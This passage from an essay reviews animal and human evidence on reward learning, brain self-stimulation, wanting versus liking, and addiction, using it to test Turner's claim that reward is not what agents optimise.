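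This argument is unsettled, but both sides agree that rewards teach animals which events go together. For human wants, the more important question is what exactly gets learned. In the simplest version of the standard account, dopamine gives value to the tone itself, so the tone becomes good. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning about cues. The rats learned what followed each cue, even when that was only another cue with no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. An animal that learns this way can know that the tone leads to juice and separately work out whether it wants any.

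### How need changes a reward

The size of a built-in reward depends on the state of the body as well as on the thing received. Juice is worth less to a monkey that has just drunk a litre of it, though the worked example treated it as always worth 10. Kent Berridge notes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that food is more rewarding when we are hungry, warmth when we are cold, and coolness when we are hot.

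Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point at which the body works best. Drive, written *D*, measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is how much an outcome reduces the drive:

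*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

*H* is the state of the body before the outcome and *K* is the change the outcome makes. The drive *D* is the *m*th root of the sum of all deviations from their set points, each raised to the power *n*, where *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a single deviation of *d* gives a drive of *d*².

Suppose each slice of pizza moves a woman one unit closer to being full. If she arrives four units short, her first slice cuts her drive from 16 to 9, so it is worth 7. The next three are worth 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth would take her past the set point and be worth −1. Under the formula, one unmet need also reduces the value of meeting another. If she is one unit short of food and has no other need, a slice is worth 1. If she is also three units short of water, her drive is √(1 + 81), or about 9.06, and a slice lowers it only to 9, so the slice is worth less than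 0.06. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger similarly inhibits sexual behaviour.

They prove that, if later rewards count for less, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points. Starving in order to enjoy eating loses more reward than it gains, because the meal comes later. A man who goes from full to three units short loses 9 and gets the 9 back at dinner, but at a discount factor of 0.9 that is worth only 8.1 to him at the start. In this theory, someone who maximises reward spends most of her time fed, warm and not looking for anything. So we can't conclude from a woman stopping after four slices that she is indifferent to reward.

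A meal takes time to affect the body, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates *K* from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck when the water went into the mouth but not when it went straight into the stomach, although water delivered by either route made them stop wanting more. The estimate can be wrong. Animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories, and on this account they do so because the brain treats sweetness as a sign of calories. Taste is therefore a proxy for meeting bodily needs, which is itself a proxy for reproduction.

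Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed how quickly a change of need can alter a want. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the mouth of each of 12 rats. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave them drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the lever came out without any salt water, and on its first appearance the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it.

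The rats had always found the salt water disgusting. A learner that only stored up past rewards would have kept avoiding the lever until a few good tastes had changed the lever's value. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction when the animal meets it, combining what the animal has learned with its current state. Their formula represents the current state as log κ and adds it to the learned value. Log κ is 0 if the state is the same as in training. If the lever's learned value were −3 and salt hunger made log κ equal to 5, the lever's attraction would be 2. Once the rats were no longer short of salt, the lever lost much of its appeal.

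Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived, so the instant change may apply more to being drawn towards a cue than to planning. Still, the rats in the newer experiment wanted salt because of what they knew about it and what they needed, before it had ever rewarded them.

### Food

Human wants for food follow rewards closely, and in modern conditions this often means eating more than the body needs. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks and eat ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from ingredients that people don't keep in their kitchens. The researchers matched the meals they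 offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

The volunteers rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so better taste doesn't seem to explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed diet, and it is hard to describe them as seeking more pleasure and getting it. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster. The extra eating looks more like the result of a bodily process, such as a slow signal of fullness, than of a decision.

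*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (Samuel Dicken and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with a milder result. In it, 55 adults in England spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, both designed to follow official advice on healthy eating. On average they lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one, even though they could eat as much of the ultra-processed food as they wanted. Both trials suggest that processing makes people eat more than they otherwise would, but not always enough to make them gain weight.

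### Sex

People want sex even when they use contraception, so the reward can't be conception. It seems to lie in touch, arousal and orgasm, and often in a particular partner or a new one. *Dynamic Changes in Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Efflux During the Coolidge Effect in Male Rats* (Dennis Fiorino and colleagues, 1997) reports that a male rat's dopamine rose when he met a receptive female, fell back once he had lost interest in mating, and rose again when the researchers brought in a different female.

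Sexual rewards also create learned values. In *Olfactory conditioning of sexual behavior in the male rat*, Tod Kippin and colleagues (1998) let male rats mate with females that smelled of almond. The males later tended to favour almond-scented females over unscented ones. Rats have no gene for liking almond, so the preference must have come from experience. Many human preferences may arise in a similar way, though nobody can run this experiment on people.

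Surveys show that Americans have less sex than they used to. If people simply maximised the reward from sex, we would expect those with a willing partner to have a lot of it, and more as contraception made it safer. Jean Twenge, Ryne Sherman and Brooke Wells (2017), in *Declines in Sexual Frequency among American Adults, 1989–2014*, report that Americans had sex about nine fewer times a year in the early 2010s than in the late 1990s. This was partly because more people lived without a partner, but couples who lived together were also having less sex. Neither longer working hours nor greater use of pornography explained the decline, which seems to have continued. The Institute for Family Studies (2025), in *The Sex Recession*, reports that 55 per cent of adults under 65 had sex at least weekly in 1990, compared with 37 per cent in 2024.

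Both analyses rely on what people say about their sex lives in the same American survey. How often a couple have sex depends on the less keen partner, whether their children are nearby and how tired they are. A couple who watch television instead might also find that more rewarding. So this evidence counts against the idea that people maximise sex, but less strongly against the idea that they maximise reward of all kinds. The second idea is hard to test with surveys, because almost any fall in one activity could be a switch to something more rewarding.

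### Company

Going without company has some of the same effects as going without food. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, had 40 adults spend ten hours alone, without social media or other contact, and fast for ten hours on another day. After each session, the volunteers had their brains scanned while looking at pictures of food, of people enjoying one another's company and of flowers. A midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons responded more to the pictures of food after fasting and more to the pictures of company after isolation. People who said they craved company more tended to show a stronger response to the pictures of company.

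A brain scan measures blood flow, so it can't show that the extra activity was dopamine. Ten hours alone in a laboratory is also not much like ordinary loneliness. But the result fits the idea that need changes how rewarding something is, since the same photograph produced more brain activity in people who had gone without what it showed.

Researchers have found cells in mice that may control the need for company. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found that mice reunited with others after living alone made up for the time apart with a burst of social contact, much as a hungry animal eats more when food returns. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that also helps to regulate hunger and thirst, was active during isolation and drove the mice to seek company. Another group became active at reunion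 and helped to produce something like social fullness. Seeing, hearing and smelling other mice did not satisfy the need without touch.

People also want the company of particular people. An isolated mouse may be satisfied by whichever mouse is available, but a woman who misses her sister gets little comfort from a stranger on a train. Her general need for company comes from something like the mouse's circuit, while her attachment to her sister was learned over thirty years of time together. The need for company strengthens that attachment but did not create it.

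### Is junk food mild wireheading?

Some readers of Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target thought food was the obvious counterexample. One commenter called obesity the first real-life case of wireheading, at least in a weak sense, and concluded that Turner was too optimistic. Eating a burger, like eating a doughnut, is not wireheading in the strict sense. But the commenter still has a point, because companies adjust food until people want more of it than is good for them.

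Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a bonus, *T*, to the reward for very palatable food, which the eater gets whatever her state:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*) + *T*

If *T* is 4 for the woman eating pizza, then once she is full, the next slice is worth −1 + 4 = 3, the one after that −3 + 4 = 1, and the third −5 + 4 = −1, so she eats two slices too many. In the researchers' simulations, too, the eater settles above the set point. This is only a model, and the researchers chose the bonus to produce overeating, but it shows how a stronger reward can make people fatter without taking over their lives. Strict wireheading would need a reward that kept coming however full she was.

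Turner answered that delicious food was a good but weak point in favour of people optimising reward, and that it slightly raised his estimate of how likely AI systems are to care about reward. He said that he doesn't care much about delicious food, and that the vast majority of people don't make their lives primarily about it. This seems true, since people who love food still go to work, look after their children and go on diets.

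Another commenter replied that people get full, so even someone devoted to pleasure would not eat all day. He added that our brains also reward other things, such as social acceptance and status. On this view, a great deal of what people do with their lives could be a way of getting these rewards, and writing a clever comment under Turner's essay might be a way of getting a small one.

This objection is better than the one about obesity. Turner's reply shows that food doesn't dominate most people's lives, but it wouldn't dominate the life of a reward optimiser with many sources of reward either. If a woman leaves half a cake to go to choir practice, she may get more reward from singing. But staying with the cake would also have counted as reward-seeking, so neither choice is evidence that she optimises for reward.

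The experiments on food, sex and company show that human wants follow rewards closely. People come to want whatever has been rewarding, and these wants rise and fall with need. But a want can track a reward signal without being a want for the signal. A shepherd's dog trained with biscuits may want the sheep in the pen, not the biscuit. In almost all of these experiments, the food or company arrived together with the signal, so we can't tell from them which one the animal or person wanted.

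The exception is Steinberg's rats, which kept returning to an empty port where a laser triggered a burst of dopamine in them. They may have come for the burst, or the burst may have stopped them learning that the sugar was gone. Either would explain why they still visited the next day, when the laser was off. A more telling experiment would be to let an animal trigger the burst itself and see what it would give up to do so.

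## What happens when animals and people can stimulate their own reward circuits

Rats in Montreal were the first animals to control their own reward circuits. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was sending quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in a rat's brain while the rat wandered around an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where he had last stimulated it. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current.

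### Rats that pressed for current

Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever when the only reward was a brief electrical pulse to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. The rats pressed about as often as rats do for natural rewards, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, citing a 1956 article by Olds, gives the more famous rates of up to 5,000 presses an hour, or more than one a second. Some of Olds's rats went on for 24 hours without a rest.

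Whether rats stimulated themselves depended on where the electrode was. In one early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes throughout the midbrains and forebrains of rats. The rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 of the points, avoided the current at 11, and did neither at the other 29.

In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy published the experiment closest to the popular story that rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation until they died. They put rats in a chamber for one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats got no food in the other 23 hours. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they neglected food to the point of starvation.

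These rats, however, had only one hour to eat and stimulate themselves. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats access to both food and stimulation around the clock. Those rats pressed a great deal but stopped often enough to eat, sleep and keep their weight up.

Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment comes close to Turner's test for a reward optimiser, which is whether an agent reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. If eating is the task, the starving rats behaved like reward optimisers during that hour, because they chose the current even though the food would have been rewarding too. The rats with all day to choose are harder to classify, because a rat that stops to eat may find food more rewarding than current once it is hungry enough.

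### Mice that switched on their own dopamine neurons

An electrode stimulates whatever cells and fibres lie near its tip, so Olds couldn't tell which of them the rats were working to stimulate. Steinberg and colleagues' laser method activates only dopamine neurons, and researchers can let an animal switch the laser on.

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, gave mice a lever that switched on a laser to stimulate their dopamine neurons. The mice learned to press it without getting any food or other natural reward, and they did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do as they fill up. A natural prediction error fades as the mouse comes to expect the reward, but the laser makes the neurons fire however well the mouse expects the light. The model of overeating had no reward of this kind, since even very palatable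 food eventually stopped being worth eating more of.

The mice did not necessarily take as much stimulation as they could get, though. Rossi and colleagues found that the mice changed how fast they pressed when the number of presses needed for each burst changed, and suggest that the mice were controlling the rate of stimulation. A mouse that keeps stimulation near a preferred rate wants it in some sense but isn't maximising it.

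In a 2018 experiment at the University of Geneva, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues tested whether mice would accept electric shocks to keep stimulating their own dopamine neurons. The 109 mice first got used to pressing a lever to activate these neurons with a laser. The researchers then sometimes gave the mice a weak shock to the feet when they earned the laser stimulation. Swissinfo reports that about 60 per cent of the mice carried on as before, while about 40 per cent pressed less often to avoid the shocks.

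Before the shocks began, the two groups had pressed at about the same rate and worked about equally hard when the researchers kept raising the number of presses needed for each burst. So the mice that later stopped don't seem to have found the laser less attractive. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 of the mice over two months, those that persisted most at the start generally still persisted most at the end.

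The mice that persisted had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps an animal weigh its options, to the dorsal striatum, which helps turn decisions into actions. To test whether this contributed to their persistence, the researchers strengthened the connection in mice that had stopped, and those mice began to press despite the shocks. Weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

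All the mice were genetically identical, so inherited differences can't explain the split, and the Geneva group doesn't know what does. Other researchers have since found a similar division using a shock with every third burst of laser light (*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*).

Pain matters to a learner as well as reward, so a mouse that gives up the laser because the shocks outweigh it could be maximising the total, while one that carries on could be doing badly by the same standard. Persistence therefore doesn't show which mice are reward-maximisers. The experiment does establish that activating dopamine neurons is enough to make every mouse work, though only some will accept pain for it. A bare chamber also has little else to attract a mouse, so even the persistent ones weren't giving up much besides comfort.

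### Robert Heath's patients

The first people to stimulate themselves this way were patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University. Heath implanted electrodes in people with schizophrenia, epilepsy and other disorders, and gave some of them buttons to press.

His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients and what they said about the sensations. It concludes that patients will stimulate parts of the brain very often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Experiments on rats could not have provided this evidence, because rats can't explain why they press a lever.

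In HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the physiologist José Delgado describes one of Heath's patients, a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator that counted his presses over seventeen weeks. He most often pressed the button for the septal area. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The stimulation greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he also had a medical reason to press. Another patient, who had epilepsy, enjoyed stimulating the same region, and it often gave him sexual thoughts.

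A third man seems to have enjoyed the stimulation much more. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old with epilepsy and suicidal depression, called B-19, who reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and sexual desire. In one three-hour session he stimulated himself about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds, and he protested vigorously when the researchers disconnected him.

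Moan and Heath were using the pleasure from brain stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* explains that the American Psychiatric Association still classed homosexuality as a disorder when Heath carried out the experiment in 1970. That helps explain why Heath saw it as treatment, but it doesn't excuse what he did to a suicidal patient. According to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), press and professional accounts praised the programme for almost twenty years before it began to draw sharp public criticism in the early 1970s. An article in The New York Review of Books recounts that two of Heath's early patients died of brain abscesses after he implanted their electrodes.

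The ethical failings also make the results harder to trust. Heath claimed that 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia had improved markedly or significantly, but he had no adequate control group, and other psychiatrists doubted that his electrodes were in the right place. His patients depended on him for treatment and probably knew what he hoped to hear. A wish to please Heath could explain B-19's descriptions of bliss more easily than his 1,500 presses, because he would hardly have needed to press that often to please him.

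### Two later patients

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of compulsive self-stimulation in a person. Doctors had implanted an electrode in the right thalamus of a 48-year-old American woman to treat severe chronic pain, and had given her a device to control the current. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations, which were best at almost full power.

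At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her personal hygiene. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report, which says that she developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and often tried to tamper with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years she also had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and at times did almost nothing.

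Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation (treatment with implanted electrodes). That seems a fair reading of the case. But the patient was using the device for severe pain, so she may have been stimulating herself at least partly to relieve it.

Another patient had no button and had to ask for more stimulation. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

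| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 the ecstasy felt almost out of control, which made him anxious again. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, partly because a higher voltage would have drained an expensive battery. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man accepted this, but he later stopped coming for check-ups and the doctors lost track of him.

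Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article on whether doctors should grant such requests. They saw nothing wrong in principle with raising someone's mood this way, but thought the benefits were unproven and the costs high. The request is relevant to what people maximise because it was modest. The man had felt a perfect 10 the day before, but he asked only to be a little happier. He may have wanted no more than that, or he may have guessed that a doctor would be more likely to agree to a small increase.

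Other patients have reacted differently to electrodes. *What's in a "Smile?"* (Okun, Bowers and colleagues, 2004) describes stimulation that produced smiles and euphoria during surgery. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats depression by stimulating another region, near the front of the brain. Her first patient described a sudden calm, like seeing the first shoots of spring. A later patient, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did.

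Mayberg told Nautilus that doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with patients who "demand more and more current". Schlaepfer, whose group stimulates part of that system in people with depression, replied that the worst effect he had seen from too much current was a tingling, as if the patient had drunk too much coffee. The two are professional rivals, and they are talking about different electrode sites. Portenoy's patient had an electrode in the thalamus, Heath's most eager patients had theirs in the septal area, and the man in Tübingen had his in the nucleus accumbens, so these patients' experiences can't settle the argument.

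There are very few of these people, and all of them were ill. Someone in constant pain or despair may have much more to gain from a button than a healthy person would, and less in her life to compete with it. Doctors also tend to publish their strangest cases, so nobody can calculate from them how often people with such a button would use it compulsively.

### Wanting and liking

The narcoleptic man kept pressing a button that often left him frustrated, which is puzzling if people press only for pleasure. Olds and Milner's 1954 title refers only to "positive reinforcement", but two years later Olds called his article "Pleasure centers in the brain". Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

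The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have since argued that the brain produces wanting, the drive to get something, separately from liking, the enjoyment of it. The two normally occur together, as when a hungry woman wants a slice of pizza and likes it when she eats it, but experiments can produce one without the other.

Researchers measure liking in a rat by squirting a sweet or bitter liquid into its mouth and filming its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward circuits. These rats would not look for food or eat what was in front of them, and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they still licked their lips at sugar as much as normal rats did, so they apparently still liked it even though they no longer wanted food.

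Raising dopamine has the opposite effect. Mice with a genetic change that leaves more dopamine active in their brains run faster towards a sweet reward and are less easily distracted on the way, but they don't lick their lips more than other mice when they taste it.

Berridge and Valenstein found something similar with electrodes in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make a rat eat greedily, and rats will also press a lever for this kind of stimulation. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more while it was on. They did not, and some showed more signs of disgust. The current seems to have made the rats want the food more without making them enjoy it more.

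A weakness of this evidence is that it uses rats' facial reactions to measure enjoyment. A rat still licks its lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected most of its forebrain, so the movement may be partly a reflex that occurs without enjoyment. Even if so, an animal's effort to get a reward can change a great deal while its reaction to the reward stays the same. Steinberg and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since their rats did not come to prefer a flavour paired with a burst of dopamine.

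People can say how they feel, and their reports differ. B-19 and the man in Tübingen described intense pleasure. The narcoleptic man described a pleasure that was always about to arrive, which is roughly what strong wanting with little liking might feel like. Portenoy's patient enjoyed the erotic sensations, at least at first, but she kept stimulating herself after the habit had made her anxious and miserable. Berridge and Robinson's theory explains the narcoleptic man and Portenoy's patient well, but it can't fully explain B-19 unless Heath exaggerated B-19's euphoria.

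### What a reward-maximiser would maximise

If reinforcement, wanting and pleasure can occur without one another, then "people maximise reward" could mean any of three things. Someone who maximised reinforcement would act to get as much as possible of the signal that strengthens behaviour. Someone who maximised wanting would always pursue whatever her brain made most compelling at that moment. Someone who maximised pleasure would do whatever felt best over time.

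The man in Tübingen felt best at 4 volts, so a pleasure-maximiser in his place would set the stimulator's dial to 4. If 5 volts strengthened the habit of turning the dial more than 4 did, a reinforcement-maximiser would choose 5 despite the anxiety. Nobody tested this, and the voltage a patient likes best may also be the most reinforcing. But a doctor who saw a patient choose 5 volts every day could not conclude that it made him happy.

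The claim about wanting is trivial if "most compelling" only means "what a person ends up doing", because then everyone maximises it, including a woman who leaves a party to look after a sick friend. Berridge and Robinson avoid this by identifying wanting with a particular brain process that depends on dopamine and can conflict with what a person has decided to do. On their account, someone can want a thing strongly in this sense and still turn it down.

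The narcoleptic man's presses are some evidence that reinforcement or wanting can keep a person pressing a button without much pleasure. They don't show which of the two drove him, because either would lead someone who already has a button to press it. To separate them, an experimenter would need a person who wanted the current before ever feeling it, as the salt-starved rats wanted the lever associated with salt before it had done them any good.

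Portenoy's patient doesn't fit any of the three descriptions completely. She got very large amounts of whatever the electrode provided, and she plainly felt a strong compulsion to use it. But on some days she tried to have the stimulator taken away, even though she would have lost both the reinforcement and the thing she craved. She seems to have still wanted the life she had before.

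## Addictive drugs and how often people come to live for them

Very few people have had an electrode in their reward circuits, but most adults have tried a drug that acts on those circuits. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, while nicotine, heroin and alcohol do so indirectly. Drugs are therefore the closest thing to wireheading that large numbers of mostly healthy people have tried, and researchers can use surveys to estimate how many of them developed problems with drug use.

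### An error that learning can't cancel

Juice stops producing a prediction error once a monkey expects it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that an addictive drug never stops producing one, because it triggers a burst of dopamine chemically, however well the user expects it. In his model, the prediction error when someone takes the drug is

δ = max(*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now) + *D*, *D*)

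The first four terms are the ordinary prediction error plus the extra dopamine, *D*. "Max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error can never fall below *D*.

Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10, like the monkey's juice, and *D* is 2. As before, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1, and nothing of value follows the drug.

| Dose | Ordinary error plus *D* | Error with a floor of 2 | Drug's value afterwards |
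|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 2 | 13.5 |

From the fourth dose onwards, the drug's value rises by 1 each time. After a hundred doses it is 107.5, although each dose gives a reward of 10. The value keeps rising because of the floor. If the drug added 2 to every error without a floor, its value would settle at 12, where the error is 10 − 12 + 2 = 0.

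Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really rises for ever, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made each simulated dose 1 per cent less effective than the one before, the value stayed finite and the simulated user behaved much as before.

The learner in this model chooses between options in proportion to their learned values. Suppose the alternative to the drug is dinner with friends, worth 20. After four doses the learner picks the drug about 37 per cent of the time, and after a hundred doses 84 per cent. Doubling the value of dinner reduces these figures to 22 and 73 per cent. So a better alternative still makes a heavy user choose the drug less often, but the effect is smaller. Redish thought this might explain why addicts buy less of a drug when its price rises, but cut back less than people do with other goods.

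A learner like this is bad at maximising reward. Dinner gives it a reward of 20 and the drug gives it 10, or 12 if we count the extra dopamine as reward, yet it mostly takes the drug. Redish therefore calls addiction inherently irrational. He contrasts his model with the economic theory of "rational addiction", in which users maximise value over time but keep taking the drug because the benefits of quitting are so far off. His learner would be doing well only if it were trying to maximise prediction error. Before the hundredth dose, an unexpected cue for the drug would produce a prediction error of 106.5, compared with 20 for an unexpected invitation to dinner.

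### The prediction that failed

Redish's model rules out blocking with addictive drugs. Blocking is the effect in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment, where a rat that already expects sugar learns little about a new cue for it. If the reward is a drug, even an expected dose should produce a prediction error, so the rat should learn about the new cue too. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking, just as with natural rewards.

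In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued that cocaine was a poor drug for this test. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing dopamine, which leaves more of it outside the cells but also makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine makes them fire in stronger bursts, so it should be better at producing the false error that Redish described.

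They tested 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then let them press a lever that did nothing except turn on the second cue. Rats given food made 59 per cent of their presses on this lever if an earlier cue had already predicted the food, and 69 per cent if it hadn't, a difference that indicates blocking. With nicotine the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking. But a rat that had learned nothing would press this lever about 50 per cent of the time, and neither nicotine group was reliably above that. These rats had learned so little about the second cue that blocking could hardly have shown up. The contrast between food and nicotine also fell short of statistical significance, so the experiment gives the model little support.

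*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) removes the floor and just adds *D* to the error. In its model, the brain values an action at several levels, from an abstract plan such as "get some cocaine" down to particular movements. Each level learns partly from the one above, and the drug adds *D* each time, so the value at each level settles *D* higher than at the level above.

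Suppose a dose brings a reward of 10 and then a punishment of 16, so as a plan it is worth −6. If *D* is 2, the next four levels down value it at −4, −2, 0 and 2. A man could sincerely believe that another dose isn't worth it and still prepare one out of habit. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why many addicts keep taking drugs that they rate poorly and want to give up. Their model also allows blocking with drugs if the animal has had enough training with the first cue. It is therefore consistent with the cocaine result, but its prediction is less striking.

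Gambling is a problem for both models, since people can become addicted to it without taking a drug. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addictions, raises this objection to Redish. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards might act like drugs, because a gambler can't learn to predict the next win, so the errors never stop. But a gambler's prediction errors are negative as well as positive. If a slot machine pays 10 half the time, its learned value should stay around 5, with an error of about +5 after each win and −5 after each loss. These cancel out on average, so the value doesn't keep rising.

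Redish later took a broader view with Jensen and Johnson (2008), treating addiction as a result of several weaknesses in how people make decisions. That seems more plausible than a single fault, but it means nobody can use a single equation to predict how many drug users will become addicted.

### How many users become dependent

If every dose raised a drug's value in every user, we would expect nearly everyone who kept taking it to become dependent. The most familiar estimates of dependence come from James Anthony and colleagues, who in 1994 used a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to find what share of people who had ever tried each drug had become dependent on it. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) used a later American survey to estimate the chance of becoming dependent within ten years of first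 use and over a lifetime. Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects research findings, quotes both sets of figures.

| Drug | Users already dependent, 1994 estimate | Within ten years of first use, later survey | Over a lifetime, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine or tobacco | 32% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
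| Cannabis | 9% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The estimates for cannabis and for cocaine each vary fairly little, but those for nicotine range from 15.6 to 67.5 per cent. Part of the reason is that smokers often take decades to meet the criteria for dependence, whereas most people who become dependent on cocaine do so within a few years. Lifetime estimates also include projected future cases, while Anthony and colleagues counted only people who had already become dependent, and some of their participants were still teenagers.

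The two surveys also differed in whom they called a user. Anthony and colleagues included anyone who had ever tried tobacco. The later survey generally counted cigarette smokers only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, which left out the many people who tried a few and disliked them. Lopez-Quintero's abstract gives 15,918 nicotine users and 28,907 alcohol users, a much bigger gap than there would be if one cigarette were enough to count.

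Researchers can avoid some of this by looking only at people who use a drug regularly. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) covers people who had used a drug at least weekly in the past year. This is a better way to find out what continued exposure does to someone, but it misses people who stopped because they disliked the drug or noticed that they were getting too fond of it.

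Being dependent on a drug is also far from living for it. Psychiatrists diagnosed dependence when someone met several criteria from a list that included withdrawal symptoms, taking more than intended, and failing to cut down. A woman who has tried four times to stop smoking, and who slips out of her brother's wedding for a cigarette, may well qualify. But she still went to the wedding, and she would be baffled to hear that she lived for nicotine. The share of users who come to live for a drug must therefore be smaller than the share who become dependent, though we can't tell from the surveys how much smaller.

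Cougle and his colleagues, who studied weekly users, note that earlier studies found a higher risk of dependence among people with lower incomes, less education or another psychiatric disorder. This may be because these people have fewer other rewards in their lives, but stress, heavier use and easier access to drugs could also explain the pattern.

### When something else is on offer

During the Vietnam War, many American soldiers used heroin in Vietnam, where it was cheap and very pure, and then went home. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had come home in September 1971. About a third of ordinary returning soldiers had tried heroin in Vietnam, and about a fifth said they had been addicted to narcotics there. Of those who had been addicted, only about 5 per cent became addicted again in their first year home, and about 12 per cent within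 three years.

Many of these men took heroin again at least once after they got back, so they hadn't lost access to it. Jobs, wives and children may have mattered more to them than the drug, but other changes could also explain why their addiction ended. Heroin was weaker and more expensive in America, the men had left behind the places and people they associated with it, and the army tested their urine before letting them fly home. Robins's findings show that addiction often ends when circumstances change, but not which changes mattered most.

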